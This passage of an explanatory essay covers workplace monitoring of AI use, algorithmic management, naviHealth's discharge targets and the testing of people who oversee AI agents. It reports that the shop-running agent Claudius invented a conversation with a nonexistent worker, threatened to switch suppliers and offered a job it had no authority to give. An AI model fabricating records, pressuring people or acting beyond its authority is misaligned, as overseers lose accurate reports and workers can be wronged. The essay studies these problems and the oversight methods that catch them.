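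The correlation may well be real but still be a poor guide to individuals. Capable teams may adopt new tools earlier, in which case their token use reflects their ability rather than causing their results. A pattern across teams also may not hold within one, where the heaviest token user might be the best engineer or someone who left an agent running overnight.

Amazon advises managers to do more than rank teams by AI adoption. They should find out why teams in the lowest tenth aren't using AI effectively, and check whether those in the highest tenth are delivering more. Engineers whose work doesn't benefit from current tools should document the reasons, which Amazon promises to treat as "a finding, not a failing". In *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, a consultant's commentary, Neely (2026) points out that the memo containing this promise also describes people who don't adopt AI as falling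 behind. Engineers who find that AI doesn't help them may therefore prefer not to say so. Amazon has also adopted a measure called normalised deployments, which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. This should be harder to inflate than a token count, but someone has to decide which code is useful.

Employees at other companies have behaved similarly. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked roughly 85,000 workers by the number of tokens they used. According to Fortune, it recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per worker, and neither Mark Zuckerberg nor Andrew Bosworth was in the top 250. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes Salesforce developers who asked AI tools to build things they would never use, and others who looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average.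 If everyone aimed for 5% above last month's average, the average would rise by about 80% in a year without anybody doing more work.

### When relying on AI looks bad

These employers wanted their staff to use more AI, and the staff knew it. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) tested what happens when workers suspect that an evaluator will hold their AI use against them.

Almog hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, to sort blurred pictures into 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. For each of 50 pictures, the worker picked a category and then saw the recommendation of an AI model that was right 85% of the time. If the two differed, the worker could keep the first answer or switch. The job paid $10, and a personnel specialist would score the workers to help decide who could do it again for $20.

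A third of the workers knew the specialist would see only how many of their final answers were correct. The rest knew the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. This visibility reduced switching from 30.5% of pictures to 26.2%, and accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Workers whose switching was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Almog calculated that they would have done about as well by rejecting some of the AI's recommendations at random.

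The workers knew that the specialist had been told to judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be in the same job, again with the AI's help. None of them was as accurate alone as the AI, so ignoring it was a bad way to impress the specialist. Half of the workers in the visible groups also learned that the specialist knew about their strong record on Upwork. This made no difference, and some said afterwards that it had raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

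The workers had some reason for their suspicions. Almog later asked some returning workers to score other workers' profiles, and paid them more if the person they were paired with was accurate. These scorers added about one point for each percentage point of accuracy and took off 0.36 for each percentage point of reliance on AI. Accepting three more recommendations therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than getting one picture wrong.

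Another part of the experiment suggests that the workers were afraid of seeming to lack confidence in their own judgement. They could choose whether the public feedback from Almog's firm emphasised their effort, their skill or their confidence in their judgement. The share who chose confidence was 11.9% when the feedback was not going to mention their use of AI, and 25.8% when they expected it to show whether they had relied on AI more than average.

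### More use in one place, less in another

Almog's model of the worker's decision explains how visibility can push the use of AI in either direction. Let p be the worker's confidence in their own answer and κ the chance that the AI is right. A worker who cares only about accuracy switches whenever p is below κ. If the evaluator also sees the switches, the worker switches when

**p < κ − λ**

Here λ is the penalty the worker expects for relying on the AI once more, measured in lost accuracy. If κ is 0.85 and the worker expects a penalty of 0.36, the size that the returning workers imposed, the cutoff falls to 0.49. A worker who is 60% sure of an answer then keeps it, even though the AI's answer has an 85% chance of being right. If the evaluator rewards the use of AI, λ is negative and the cutoff rises, which also lowers accuracy. With a reward of 0.10, the cutoff is 0.95, so a worker who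 is 90% sure of an answer gives it up for the AI's, which is less likely to be right.

How people respond to the number therefore depends on what they believe the person looking at it wants. The freelancers thought heavy use would make them seem unsure of themselves. Light use looked bad at Amazon, and at the medical-device company it could also lead to a fine.

The kind of harm depends on how closely the measure is tied to the work. A freelancer could lower the count only by keeping an answer that the AI would have changed, so the work suffered. An Amazon engineer could give an agent a meaningless task and do the real job as before, which mainly wasted computing power. The same engineer might face both pressures, running useless jobs to avoid looking like a laggard and taking basic questions to a private account to avoid looking incompetent. The resulting record would be a poor guide to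 how much that engineer used AI and what they needed help with.

### Does monitoring improve performance?

Research on older forms of electronic monitoring covers far more people than these studies of AI use. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* describes two reviews of it. Cornelius König, a psychologist at Saarland University, reviewed the research in 2025 and found little evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance. Daniel Ravid, a management researcher at the University of New Mexico, published a meta-analysis in 2022 that combined studies of more than 23,000 people in laboratories, call centres, offices and police patrols. It found no correlation between monitoring and performance. Stress tended to increase under every type of monitoring, whether subtle or invasive, but the article gives no figure for the increase.

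König thinks people may work harder at first but then get used to being watched and return to their routines. Body cameras do not seem to change how police officers behave in the long run. Ravid points to workarounds, such as tapping a keyboard now and then while reading a book at lunch. Monitoring can also improve the number the employer watches while something else gets worse, as the economic theory of jobs with several tasks predicts. For example, truck drivers broke limits on their hours less often under electronic monitoring, but Scientific American mentions a 2020 study in which monitored drivers were more likely to crash.

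These results weaken one part of the economic case for using coordination data. In the earlier worked example, a more precise signal led the employer to strengthen the incentive, and the worker's effort nearly tripled. On average, real monitoring does not seem to produce a gain anywhere near that size. The comparison is loose, because many employers who monitor workers don't tie pay to the results, and König says that some collect terabytes of data with no idea what to do with them. An average effect of zero can also mean that monitoring helps in some workplaces and does harm in others.

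The meta-analysis also doesn't show whether a measure can identify good workers, because a metric could rank people correctly even if collecting it didn't improve their work.

Some monitoring appears to help. An Australian mining company reported that brainwave-tracking headbands had cut fatigue-related accidents to almost zero. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible because fatigue directly causes such accidents, and a miner about to fall asleep at the controls has little to gain from hiding it. A request count is a much less direct measure of what an employer wants to know about an engineer, and the engineer can change it much more easily.

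How managers explain their decisions also matters. In a 2024 study of remote workers on Upwork, the best performers became nearly 20% less productive after they were allowed to turn off the monitoring software without being told why. Their productivity did not fall when they were told that they had earned this freedom through impressive work. The software had apparently helped keep them productive, but recognition from a manager could take its place. The researchers concluded that companies might get more from spending on good managers than on monitoring software.

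Ravid's meta-analysis also found that people who clearly understood how their employer monitored them, and how it would use the data, had a greater sense of fairness and were more satisfied with their jobs. This benefit to morale gives employers a reason to be open about their dashboards, though it isn't evidence of better work.

Coaching is probably the best setting for using AI traces to help individuals, because an engineer who wants to improve has no reason to hide failed attempts unless the coach also writes their performance appraisal.

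## What changes when an AI system does the managing?

In most of the workplaces described so far, software supplied the numbers and a human manager decided whether to use them against workers. When software assigns the work too, the record can also be used to check who followed instructions.

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who had used a decision-making system in their jobs for at least three months. Each interview took about 90 minutes at the person's workplace and included a demonstration of the system. Six were doctors, whose software suggested diagnoses or flagged problems on scans but left the decision to them. Five worked in banks, where software approved or refused loans and the banker had to explain the decision to the customer.

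The other five worked with systems that the researchers classed as managers. Two crew members at chains and a supply chain analyst used software that assigned work or resources. A recruiting director and a marketing manager received software recommendations that their colleagues expected them to follow.

These systems were mostly scheduling and decision-support programs, and none were AI agents of the kind that write code. The interviews are also at least two years old, since a paper based on the second half of the same sessions came out in 2024. But software that routes tasks between people and agents would put workers in much the same position as the last five.

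### Following the system needs no excuse

The scheduling system was meant to put people at the right stations, but it also recorded who had ignored it. One crew member called it "a new manager" and said that a person now came in once a week to check that the staff were following it. Another said the visitor would "nag because it shows that we don't".

The recruiting director had no such visitor. The software's recommendation was where the discussion started, and "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". A recruiter whose hire turns out badly can point to the software if it recommended that candidate, but otherwise has only their own judgement to point to. So a recruiter who slightly prefers another candidate may keep quiet, even if recruiters are usually right in such cases. In Kellogg and colleagues' terms, the software only recommends, but the risk of blame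 for disagreeing makes the recommendation work more like a restriction.

Lee and colleagues found this in all five cases, though this partly follows from their definition, which counted a recommendation system as a manager only if people were expected to follow it and had to justify doing otherwise. The interviews are better evidence of how this feels than of how often it happens. Compliance was also far from complete. The second crew member's colleagues followed the system for a while after each round of nagging, then went back to doing what they preferred.

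Workers also had fewer reasons to talk to managers once the software assigned stations. When a human manager draws up a rota, workers can ask for the reasons behind it or argue for an exception, and new staff learn how the workplace runs from these conversations. The second crew member missed the contact with managers and other workers.

The managers' side of the study rests mainly on the supply chain analyst, who was annoyed by people who ignored the system: "it breaks everything for everyone else". This is a serious argument. Suppose software reserves the last pallet of a part for one order, and a worker who doesn't know that uses it for another. The worker's problem is solved, but someone two departments away is now missing the part. Managers valued the system because they could see these connections, while workers saw mostly their own assignments. The researchers didn't interview anyone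 who had decided to install such a system, so the study doesn't show what employers expected from it or whether they got it.

### Why one decision is hard to dispute

The second crew member worked early shifts with two other people and wanted to know why one colleague was "always, always at the bar". Somebody has to work the bar each morning, so only a run of assignments shows that the system is following some rule. If the system picked one of the three at random each day, that colleague would have a one-in-three chance of getting the bar on any given morning, and a one in 3¹⁰ chance, or about one in 59,000, of getting it ten mornings running.

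The schedule doesn't show which rule produced it. The crew member guessed that the system favoured whoever was faster or better, then added, "But is it actually?" If the guess was right, the scheduling program had been rating the staff all along, but only their assigned positions were published. The ratings could also reinforce themselves, because a person who works at the bar every day gets faster at it.

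Explaining Tuesday's assignment would not help much with this. Workers would need to see the criteria, the data behind them and several weeks of assignments, and they would probably need to compare notes, since each sees only part of the pattern. Lee and colleagues recommend giving workers a way to challenge recurring decisions collectively. An employer might reasonably worry that staff who know the exact rule will game it, as Amazon's pickers did with their routes.

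The bankers had a different problem because customers asked them why the software had refused a loan, and they often didn't know. Lee and colleagues call this accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning a worker has to answer for a decision the system made. They also cite a 2026 study of frontline supervisors who were held responsible for results of algorithmic management that they could neither fully understand nor contest. Putting a human manager between the software and the staff may therefore just pass the problem to the manager.

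### A forecast of when patients would go home

naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, is a much better documented case, because reporters obtained its internal targets. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news site, investigated it in 2023, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces their articles.

naviHealth managed the care that patients receive after leaving hospital, mostly for Medicare Advantage plans, which are private insurance plans that the US government pays for, mainly for people over 65. Its software, nH Predict, took details such as a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities, compared them with a database of six million earlier patients, and estimated how many days of rehabilitation the patient would need.

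There were good reasons to want such a forecast. Nursing homes had a history of keeping patients for longer than necessary and billing for it. Most people would rather be at home, where they also run less risk of infection, and families need time to install a ramp or arrange help. Several former employees told STAT that the software was useful for understanding what a patient was likely to need. Their complaint was about what the company did with the forecast, which changed its function in stages:

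1. **A date.** The estimate produced a projected day of discharge. Case managers, who were often therapists or nurses, had to mention it at their first visit so that patients would not be surprised when payment stopped.
2. **A schedule.** The company told staff to time their reviews so that patients could leave on exactly that day. Managers audited a log of every conversation.
3. **A default.** After Optum, a division of UnitedHealth, bought naviHealth in 2020, staff who asked for longer stays had to explain themselves, and those who did so repeatedly might be told they needed retraining.
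4. **A measure.** The company added up the actual days for a case manager's patients and compared the total with the forecast.
5. **A target.** The case manager's goal for 2022 was to keep the difference under 3%. For 2023 it was under 1%.
6. **A reason for discipline.** Former employees said that people who missed the target risked being disciplined or dismissed.

Documents, including a list of one case manager's goals for 2023, support the fourth and fifth stages. The last stage depends on the accounts of former employees, most of them anonymous. Amber Lynch, who gave her name, said the company fired her in 2023 for failing to meet goals that included a target for the length of stays. But the company had also faulted her for filing paperwork late and put her on a performance plan before firing her, so we can't attribute her dismissal to the target alone.

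No stage required new software. By the fifth, when a patient stayed longer than predicted, supervisors no longer took it as evidence that the forecast was wrong. They asked what the case manager should have done differently.

### What a margin of 1% means

The target applied to the patients' combined days, not to each patient's stay. If the software allotted ten patients 100 days between them, they could stay for a total of 101. A seriously ill patient could stay much longer than predicted only if others left early. A nursing-home association told a Senate inquiry about a patient whose predicted stay was 13.2 days, but who needed another 16 days of intravenous medicine. If that patient were one of the ten, the other nine would have to leave a total of 15 days early for the case manager to meet the target.

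The 2023 goal also counted short stays, including those of patients who soon went back to hospital. A patient who got worse and was readmitted after three days could therefore improve the case manager's figure.

Chance alone would have caused many of the misses. Suppose the software is right on average, with a mean stay of 17 days, and individual stays vary around the forecast with a standard deviation of eight days. (Both figures are invented, although 17 days was the forecast for one patient in the reporting.) For a group of n patients, the standard deviation of the average, as a share of the forecast, is

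**8 / (17 × √n)**

| Patients in the total | Typical chance variation | Chance of overshooting by more than 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (one case manager, one month) | 6.7% | 44% |
| 500 (one case manager, one year) | 2.1% | 32% |
| 100,000 (a whole company) | 0.15% | Almost none |

A 1% margin is a sensible test for a whole company, because if 100,000 patients stay 1% longer than forecast, something is wrong with either the forecast or the care. When the same test is applied to one case manager, the result is almost entirely down to chance. A case manager who makes every decision correctly would still fail in nearly half of all months, and the only dependable way to pass is to push for early discharges whenever the total is above forecast.

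A naviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the 1% figure was based on company-wide data and was one of several measures of performance. She said that supervisors looked into the reasons when somebody missed it and did not judge anyone on it alone. UnitedHealth said naviHealth did not give employees incentives to use a tool to deny care. It said that medical directors following Medicare's rules, not "a tool or a performance goal tied to any single quality metric", made the decisions to refuse payment.

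This reply does not rule out a personal target, since a measure can count against someone even if other measures do too. Case managers collected the records, ran the software and recommended more care or a denial, and a physician employed by naviHealth made the final decision. But when staff complained in 2021 that one physician kept overturning their recommendations, a supervisor answered that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". Like the bankers who had to answer for the loan software, Lynch had to face angry families, and she began telling them that she was just a messenger.

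### The lawsuit

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in November 2023, alleging that the software had replaced doctors' judgement. The case concerns patients' rights, not employees', but it may resolve some open questions about the staff.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed several of the families' claims in 2025 but kept those for breach of contract and breach of good faith. UnitedHealth's policy documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would decide insurance claims, so the remaining question is whether they did. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required the company to hand over performance evaluation, pay and discipline records, going back to November 2017, for everyone who made recommendations about this kind of care. The judge refused the families' request for the disciplinary records of all naviHealth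 employees. Records from before and after the company adopted the software should show whether the software changed how managers judged case managers.

According to a Senate report cited in the same order, UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the software in 2019. The timing fits the families' account, but the company made other changes besides the software that year, so the increase alone doesn't show which change caused it.

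In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, UnitedHealth Group denies nearly all the allegations and notes that the court has not certified the case as a class action. No court has yet ruled on whether the software decided claims. In May, Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) scheduled the case to be ready for trial in December 2027, but the court has since moved at least one deadline. naviHealth has been called Home & Community Care since 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

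### Human and AI managers compared

At naviHealth, people set and enforced the target, so experiments are a better way to find out whether workers mind having software in charge or only mind its instructions.

In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018), by Min Kyung Lee, who also worked on the interview study, participants read about a decision at work and learned that either a human manager or an algorithm had made it. They considered the two equally fair at assigning tasks and setting schedules, but they thought the algorithm was less fair at hiring and evaluating people, and trusted it less. The scenarios were hypothetical, and attitudes may have changed now that so many people use AI. Still, employees could accept software that assigns tasks and later find its records used for evaluations they would not have accepted from it.

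Being watched by software can be easier to bear than being watched by a boss. In *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (2021), Roshni Raveendhran and Nathanael Fast found that people accepted behaviour tracking more readily when only technology was involved, because they expected less negative judgement. This advantage of AI managers lasts only while no person looks at the data.

*The Janus Face of Artificial Intelligence Feedback* (2021), by Siliang Tong and colleagues, describes a field experiment in which employees received feedback on their work from either an AI system or human managers. The AI's feedback made employees more productive, but telling them that it came from an AI made them less productive. This drop was smaller among employees who had been at the company longer. When two such effects are about the same size, they cancel out, and a simple comparison of human and AI managers will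 show no difference in performance.

AI can also reduce the amount of managing people do. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that software developers who adopted AI tools spent less time on project management and coordination and more on technical work, which made their work more autonomous. It often found little organisational change in traditional companies. The developers used AI as a tool and were not managed by it, which may explain why their experience was so different from the crew members'.

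### Businesses run by AI agents

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a version of Anthropic's Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, dealt with customers and kept notes on things like the shop's cash balance. It couldn't lift anything, so it asked Andon Labs employees to restock the shelves and paid an hourly fee for their time. Anthropic's account includes no scores or rankings of these workers. The two companies had set up the shop and could overrule the agent or shut it down.

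Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with somebody called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. Nobody's job was at risk, but an agent that invents a conversation could also falsely report that a worker broke a promise, and a manager reading its notes later might have no reason to doubt them. An automatic log, such as a record of requests and times, is safer in this respect than an agent's summary of what people said and did.

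When someone reported shoplifting in a later phase of the project, Claudius offered them a job as a security officer at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was well below California's minimum.

Andon Labs went further in 2026 with a shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and decided whom to hire. Andon Labs was the legal employer and guaranteed the workers' pay, so they could not lose their wages on the agent's judgement alone. Companies ran these demonstrations to see how agents fail, with only a handful of workers and with engineers watching closely. The demonstrations don't show how a large employer would treat thousands of people, or whether it would keep the same guarantee once the agent was saving it money.

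## Can a company monitor its AI agents without monitoring its staff?

A company can only partly avoid monitoring its staff when it monitors its AI agents. The agent that ran Anthropic's shop invented a conversation with a worker, which is a good reason to log agents' actions automatically. These logs are more important when an agent can delete files, spend money or change a product that customers rely on. If something goes wrong, an investigator will also want to know who approved the action and what that person could see at the time, but a log that names approvers also records how they work.

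Most of the records described so far began as a way to save money or time. Safety is a stronger reason to keep them, and workers may share it, since the log can show that an agent misled the person who approved its work.

### How keeping records changes the work

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) builds on Philip Agre's 1993 description of how organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. Agre called this "capture" and divided it into five phases: analysis, articulation, imposition, instrumentation and elaboration.

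Suppose a company wants a person to approve every change that an AI agent makes to its code. It starts by analysing reviews into units, such as a proposal, a decision and a time. It then articulates how these units fit together, so that every proposal has to end in "approve", "reject" or "ask for changes". It imposes this scheme on its staff, perhaps by blocking any change without a recorded approval. It instruments the process with software that logs each decision, and reviewers begin to act with the log in mind. The software doesn't record a reviewer's vague doubt, because there is no button for it. Elaboration is whatever the company later does with the logs, including matching them against other records, such as faults that customers reported.

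Chappidi and colleagues argue that rules meant to hold an organisation to account can set off the same process, which they call accountability capture. They use office attendance to show how records and behaviour affect each other. Some employers count how often staff tap their badges at the door. Some staff responded by tapping in and leaving soon afterwards, a habit known as coffee badging. Amazon then set a minimum visit of two hours, which requires a record of when people leave as well as when they arrive.

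The researchers surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who worked with algorithmic systems or managed them. In 87% of cases, the respondent's organisation automatically recorded information about its system. When asked what the records were for, 74% chose monitoring or improving the system's performance, 47% chose "to monitor or improve staff performance" and 31% chose legal compliance.

Twenty-three respondents said that employees had tried to evade or resist the record-keeping. One described people who altered large amounts of data to meet their targets, then changed the data back after the audit. But of the 58 who said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 thought the change was for the better, and some had seen colleagues become more careful. Only 18% considered re-use of the data a concern.

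The survey shows that records of systems and records of staff often overlap. It doesn't show that safety records turned into appraisal records, because respondents could choose several purposes and the figures don't show which came first. The 47% also includes employers that use the records for coaching. The respondents came from an online panel of people with experience in software development, and the people whose work the records describe might have answered differently.

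### Why a log of approvals is not enough

A company could avoid monitoring its reviewers by logging only their approvals, but an approval is weak evidence that anyone examined the work properly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed it in only 28 of 71 attempts. When they failed, they usually rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

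They went beyond the required test in 65 of the 71 attempts, but often only by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five attempts they produced output that exposed the defect but did not recognise what the output meant.

Counting activity wouldn't have identified the good reviewers either. Participants who fixed a defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, probably because they were reading or thinking. Monitoring software that treats time without typing as idleness would have rated the better reviewers lower. The tasks were small and little was at stake, so the success rate may not apply to professional reviewers, but a company that relies on its approval log would have the same difficulty telling a careful review from a superficial one.

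### Measuring the overseers

Some researchers therefore want to test the people who oversee AI agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that prolonged use of agents wears down the attention and skill people need to supervise them. They suggest several ways to detect this, including planting known errors, called canaries, in an agent's work.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) is about companies whose agents increasingly do the research that produces the next AI models. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people at OpenAI and Anthropic review less than 0.01% of what the companies' internal agents do, and AI monitors check most of the rest. Outside testers have planted faults to see what those monitors miss, but no company has published a similar test of its human reviewers. For decisions reserved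 for humans, such as whether to deploy a model, they suggest measuring how many deliberately flawed proposals staff override.

| Measure | What it is meant to detect | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same | Fading attention | The reviewer has learned the job |
| The reviewer disagrees with the agent less often | Growing deference to the agent | The agent has improved |
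| The reviewer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise | Superficial review | The agent now supplies the information unasked |
| The reviewer misses planted errors | Weakened judgement | The errors were unusually hard to find |
| Staff approve deliberately flawed proposals for major decisions | Rubber-stamping | There were too few proposals to tell |

Mitchell and colleagues want someone who misses an error to get a break, a different task or more training. They also warn that these measures are a form of workplace surveillance, that employers could re-use the data in performance evaluations, and that a measure can stop working once people try to score well on it. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report their results to the government, so their proposal concerns the company's performance. But a company may authorise only a handful of senior people to approve a deployment,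 and anyone who sees the score for such a small group can infer a lot about each member.

### If the score affects pay or dismissal

Neither paper tests what happens when an overseer's pay or job depends on these numbers, so we have to infer the likely effects mainly from the incentives, with some help from other evidence.

In the programming study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it. Only the second average would meet a target of six minutes per review. Some of the extra time on the successful tasks probably went on repairing the code, so careful reading alone may not take twice as long. But a reviewer who is short of time has a reason to choose the quicker answer. With an AI agent, that will often be approval, because a rejection needs an explanation and usually another review.

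Rucker and Armstrong report in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* that the American health insurer Cigna tracked every minute its doctors spent deciding whether to pay for care. Debby Day, one of those doctors, read medical studies and patients' records before deciding, and completed fewer cases than many of her peers. She said Cigna threatened to fire her. In an extract on the research blog beSpacific, Day also describes colleagues who kept pace by quickly denying requests, which apparently took little more than pasting in a nurse's wording.

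An earlier investigation by the news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described an internal spreadsheet that listed Cigna's medical directors by name with the number of cases each had handled. Cigna called that reporting "biased and incomplete" and says it does not tie doctors' pay to denials or to the time they take. The doctors were checking nurses' recommendations, not an AI agent's, and the account of the pressure comes largely from Day. The case still supports the idea that a speed target can discourage reviewers from doing the checks that are their job.

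A target for overrides would create a different problem, because reviewers would have to reject more good work as the agent improved. Suppose five in every 100 proposals are flawed, and the company expects reviewers to reject at least ten. A reviewer who finds all five flawed proposals must also reject five good ones to meet the target. If the agent improves and only two proposals are flawed, the reviewer has to reject eight good ones.

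Planted errors avoid this problem only if the company also counts how often reviewers reject sound proposals. Otherwise a reviewer can get a perfect score by rejecting everything. One remedy is to subtract the percentage of sound proposals rejected from the percentage of planted errors caught. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors and rejects 5% of the sound proposals then scores 75, while one who rejects everything or approves everything scores 0. But the company needs a set of proposals that it knows to be sound, and confirming that can take a lot of effort when the work is complicated.

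Mitchell and colleagues advise employers to remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, such as rewards for volume of output. They also say that nobody should review work if they benefit from its approval. This advice is sensible, but they also want employers to reward high-quality oversight. An employer can hardly reward individuals for that without judging how well each of them reviews, which would bring back the kind of performance evaluation they warn about.

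### The case for individual scores

Where a missed error can do serious harm, a team average may not be good enough. If nine of ten reviewers each catch 95% of serious flaws and the other catches 35%, together they catch 89%. But if the company assigns work at random, a tenth of the flaws go to the reviewer who misses about two in three. Patients or customers who could be hurt have a strong claim to have the company identify that reviewer. Chappidi and colleagues are generally wary of employee surveillance, but they accept that it may be desirable in high-stakes jobs such as flying aircraft, where employers also face limits on how they can use some of the data.

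Airports have scored individual security screeners for years. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger explain that many countries require systems that add stored images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, and that employers also use the results to identify poor performers. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The scores measured a skill that matters, since screeners who spotted more of the planted images also did better when testers tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

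Getting a dependable score took a lot of tests, though. About 100 planted images per screener were enough for a rough comparison if the images were hard enough. When a result has consequences for the person, specialists recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, meaning at least 80% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between people. Reaching that level took an average of 214 images per screener. The system also didn't provide usable figures for false alarms, so the researchers couldn't tell whether some screeners scored well partly by flagging images too readily.

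Someone who oversees an AI agent may review far fewer items than a screener. If they review 20 proposals a day and the company plants errors at the airport's rate of 2.9%, they would see about 0.6 planted errors a day and need roughly 370 working days, about a year and a half, to reach 214. Planting errors in one proposal out of ten would cut this to about five months, but a tenth of the reviewer's work would then be fake. The number needed would depend on how much reviewers differ and how hard the errors are. In the programming study, participants fixed 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another, so a company that dismissed someone over three or four misses could easily be punishing them for bad luck.

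### Testing the process instead

Pistillo and colleagues also propose measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers, which can be done without recording names. If a company plants 200 flaws and 30 get through, the miss rate is 15%, give or take about five percentage points. American clinical laboratories provide a precedent, since they must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples or face sanctions. People may be more careful when they suspect a test, which would make the real miss rate higher than the measured one.

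A company can also test the display that reviewers use. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three user studies on different ways of displaying an agent's work. With an existing display that listed the agent's steps at length, participants missed small but important errors. With a new display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. A company that measured only review time would have concluded that the new display had solved the problem.

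Planted errors may also help reviewers when no manager sees the results. In the programming study, where nobody's job depended on the results, participants learned after three tasks which of their solutions had failed. They fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 afterwards. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Any benefit may also be short-lived. Participants fixed half the hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is based on just six people.

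| Method | Can it find a faulty process? | Can it find a weak reviewer? | What managers learn about individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, pooled results | Yes | No | Nothing, if the team is large |
| Rechecking a sample of past decisions without names | Yes, but only faults the second reviewer can see | No | Little, unless the work reveals who reviewed it |
| Trying out new displays on volunteers | Yes, if the fault is in the display | No | Nothing about staff who don't take part |
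| Planted errors, results shown only to the reviewer | No, unless the company also pools them | Yes, but only the reviewer knows | Nothing |
| Planted errors, scores by name | Yes | Yes, after enough tests | Each person's score |

Some improvements require no scores. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotating people between tasks and sharing long reviews among several people. Employers can also ask for fewer approvals. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a person about every action can be less safe than asking about a well-chosen few. It describes a reviewer who, after approving some 300 harmless actions, is likely to approve a malicious one, and another who gets only five requests and reads each carefully. Fewer requests would also leave fewer entries about the reviewer in the log.

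For most work, a company can reasonably start with pooled tests and score individuals only if the miss rate stays high after it has fixed the display and the workload. Where a single miss could kill someone, waiting that long may be irresponsible. In either case, the company has to decide whether to store reviewers' names with the test results, because anyone with access to named results can easily rank the reviewers.

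## Which limits on the use of work data have held?

An employer can promise not to look at work data, a vendor can leave names out of a report, a union can write a limit into a contract, or someone outside management can hold the names. These limits differ in who can break them and who would notice. Meta's promise about its keystroke recordings is weak because Meta could break it alone and employees would probably not find out.

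### Five proposed safeguards

Hou and colleagues, who designed the detailed record of agents' work, recognise that retry counts and costs per developer could be misused. They propose five safeguards:

- collecting data only from developers who opt in, and letting them withdraw
- setting a minimum size for any group that appears in a report
- showing coaching data to developers and only group figures to management
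- limiting how long the company keeps raw transcripts
- banning the use of the metrics to rank individuals

They call these defaults, which suggests that a company installing such a system could change them. They have not tested any of the defaults in a workplace.

An opt-in rule lets developers refuse, but they may feel pressure to join. If eight people in a team of ten join, everybody can work out who the other two are, and a manager may wonder what they are hiding. Voluntary collection also makes the data less useful. Suppose four engineers average two retries per task and four average ten, so the team averages six. If three of those averaging ten decline, the average for the remaining five falls to 3.6. Hou and colleagues criticise existing data on coding agents for leaving out failures, and opt-in collection could leave them out again.

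Separating coaching from management works only if different people do the two jobs. In a small company the team leader may do both, and permission settings can't stop them from using what they saw while coaching in a later appraisal. Even with a separate coach, a manager can ask an engineer to bring the coaching data to an appraisal. The engineer would at least know about that request, but wouldn't know if an administrator opened the same data without asking. Detecting that would require the system to log who viewed the data and someone outside management to read the log.

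Deletion is the hardest safeguard to undo, because a manager appointed next year can't use data that no longer exist. But the proposed time limit covers raw transcripts, not the numbers computed from them. If a company deletes transcripts after 30 days but keeps monthly retry counts, it will still have twelve counts for each engineer at the annual review. Deletion can also destroy evidence that would have excused a worker. Employees usually can't check whether copies remain, so someone independent would have to.

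The ban on ranking is the only safeguard aimed directly at the harm, but a manager who already has access to the data can break it without leaving much evidence. It also doesn't cover a manager who warns everyone with more than ten retries, or one who looks up a single engineer before deciding on a raise, because neither has ranked anybody. A ban on using the data in any decision about pay, promotion or dismissal would cover both, but it would be just as hard to enforce.

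### How two averages can reveal one person

A minimum group size seems more dependable than a promise because software can hide any group that is too small. But comparing two reports that each follow the rule can still reveal one person's number.

Suppose the minimum is five. In the same week, six people average 3.0 retries, and a second report on five of them averages 2.4. The sixth person's number is then

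**(6 × 3.0) − (5 × 2.4) = 18 − 12 = 6**

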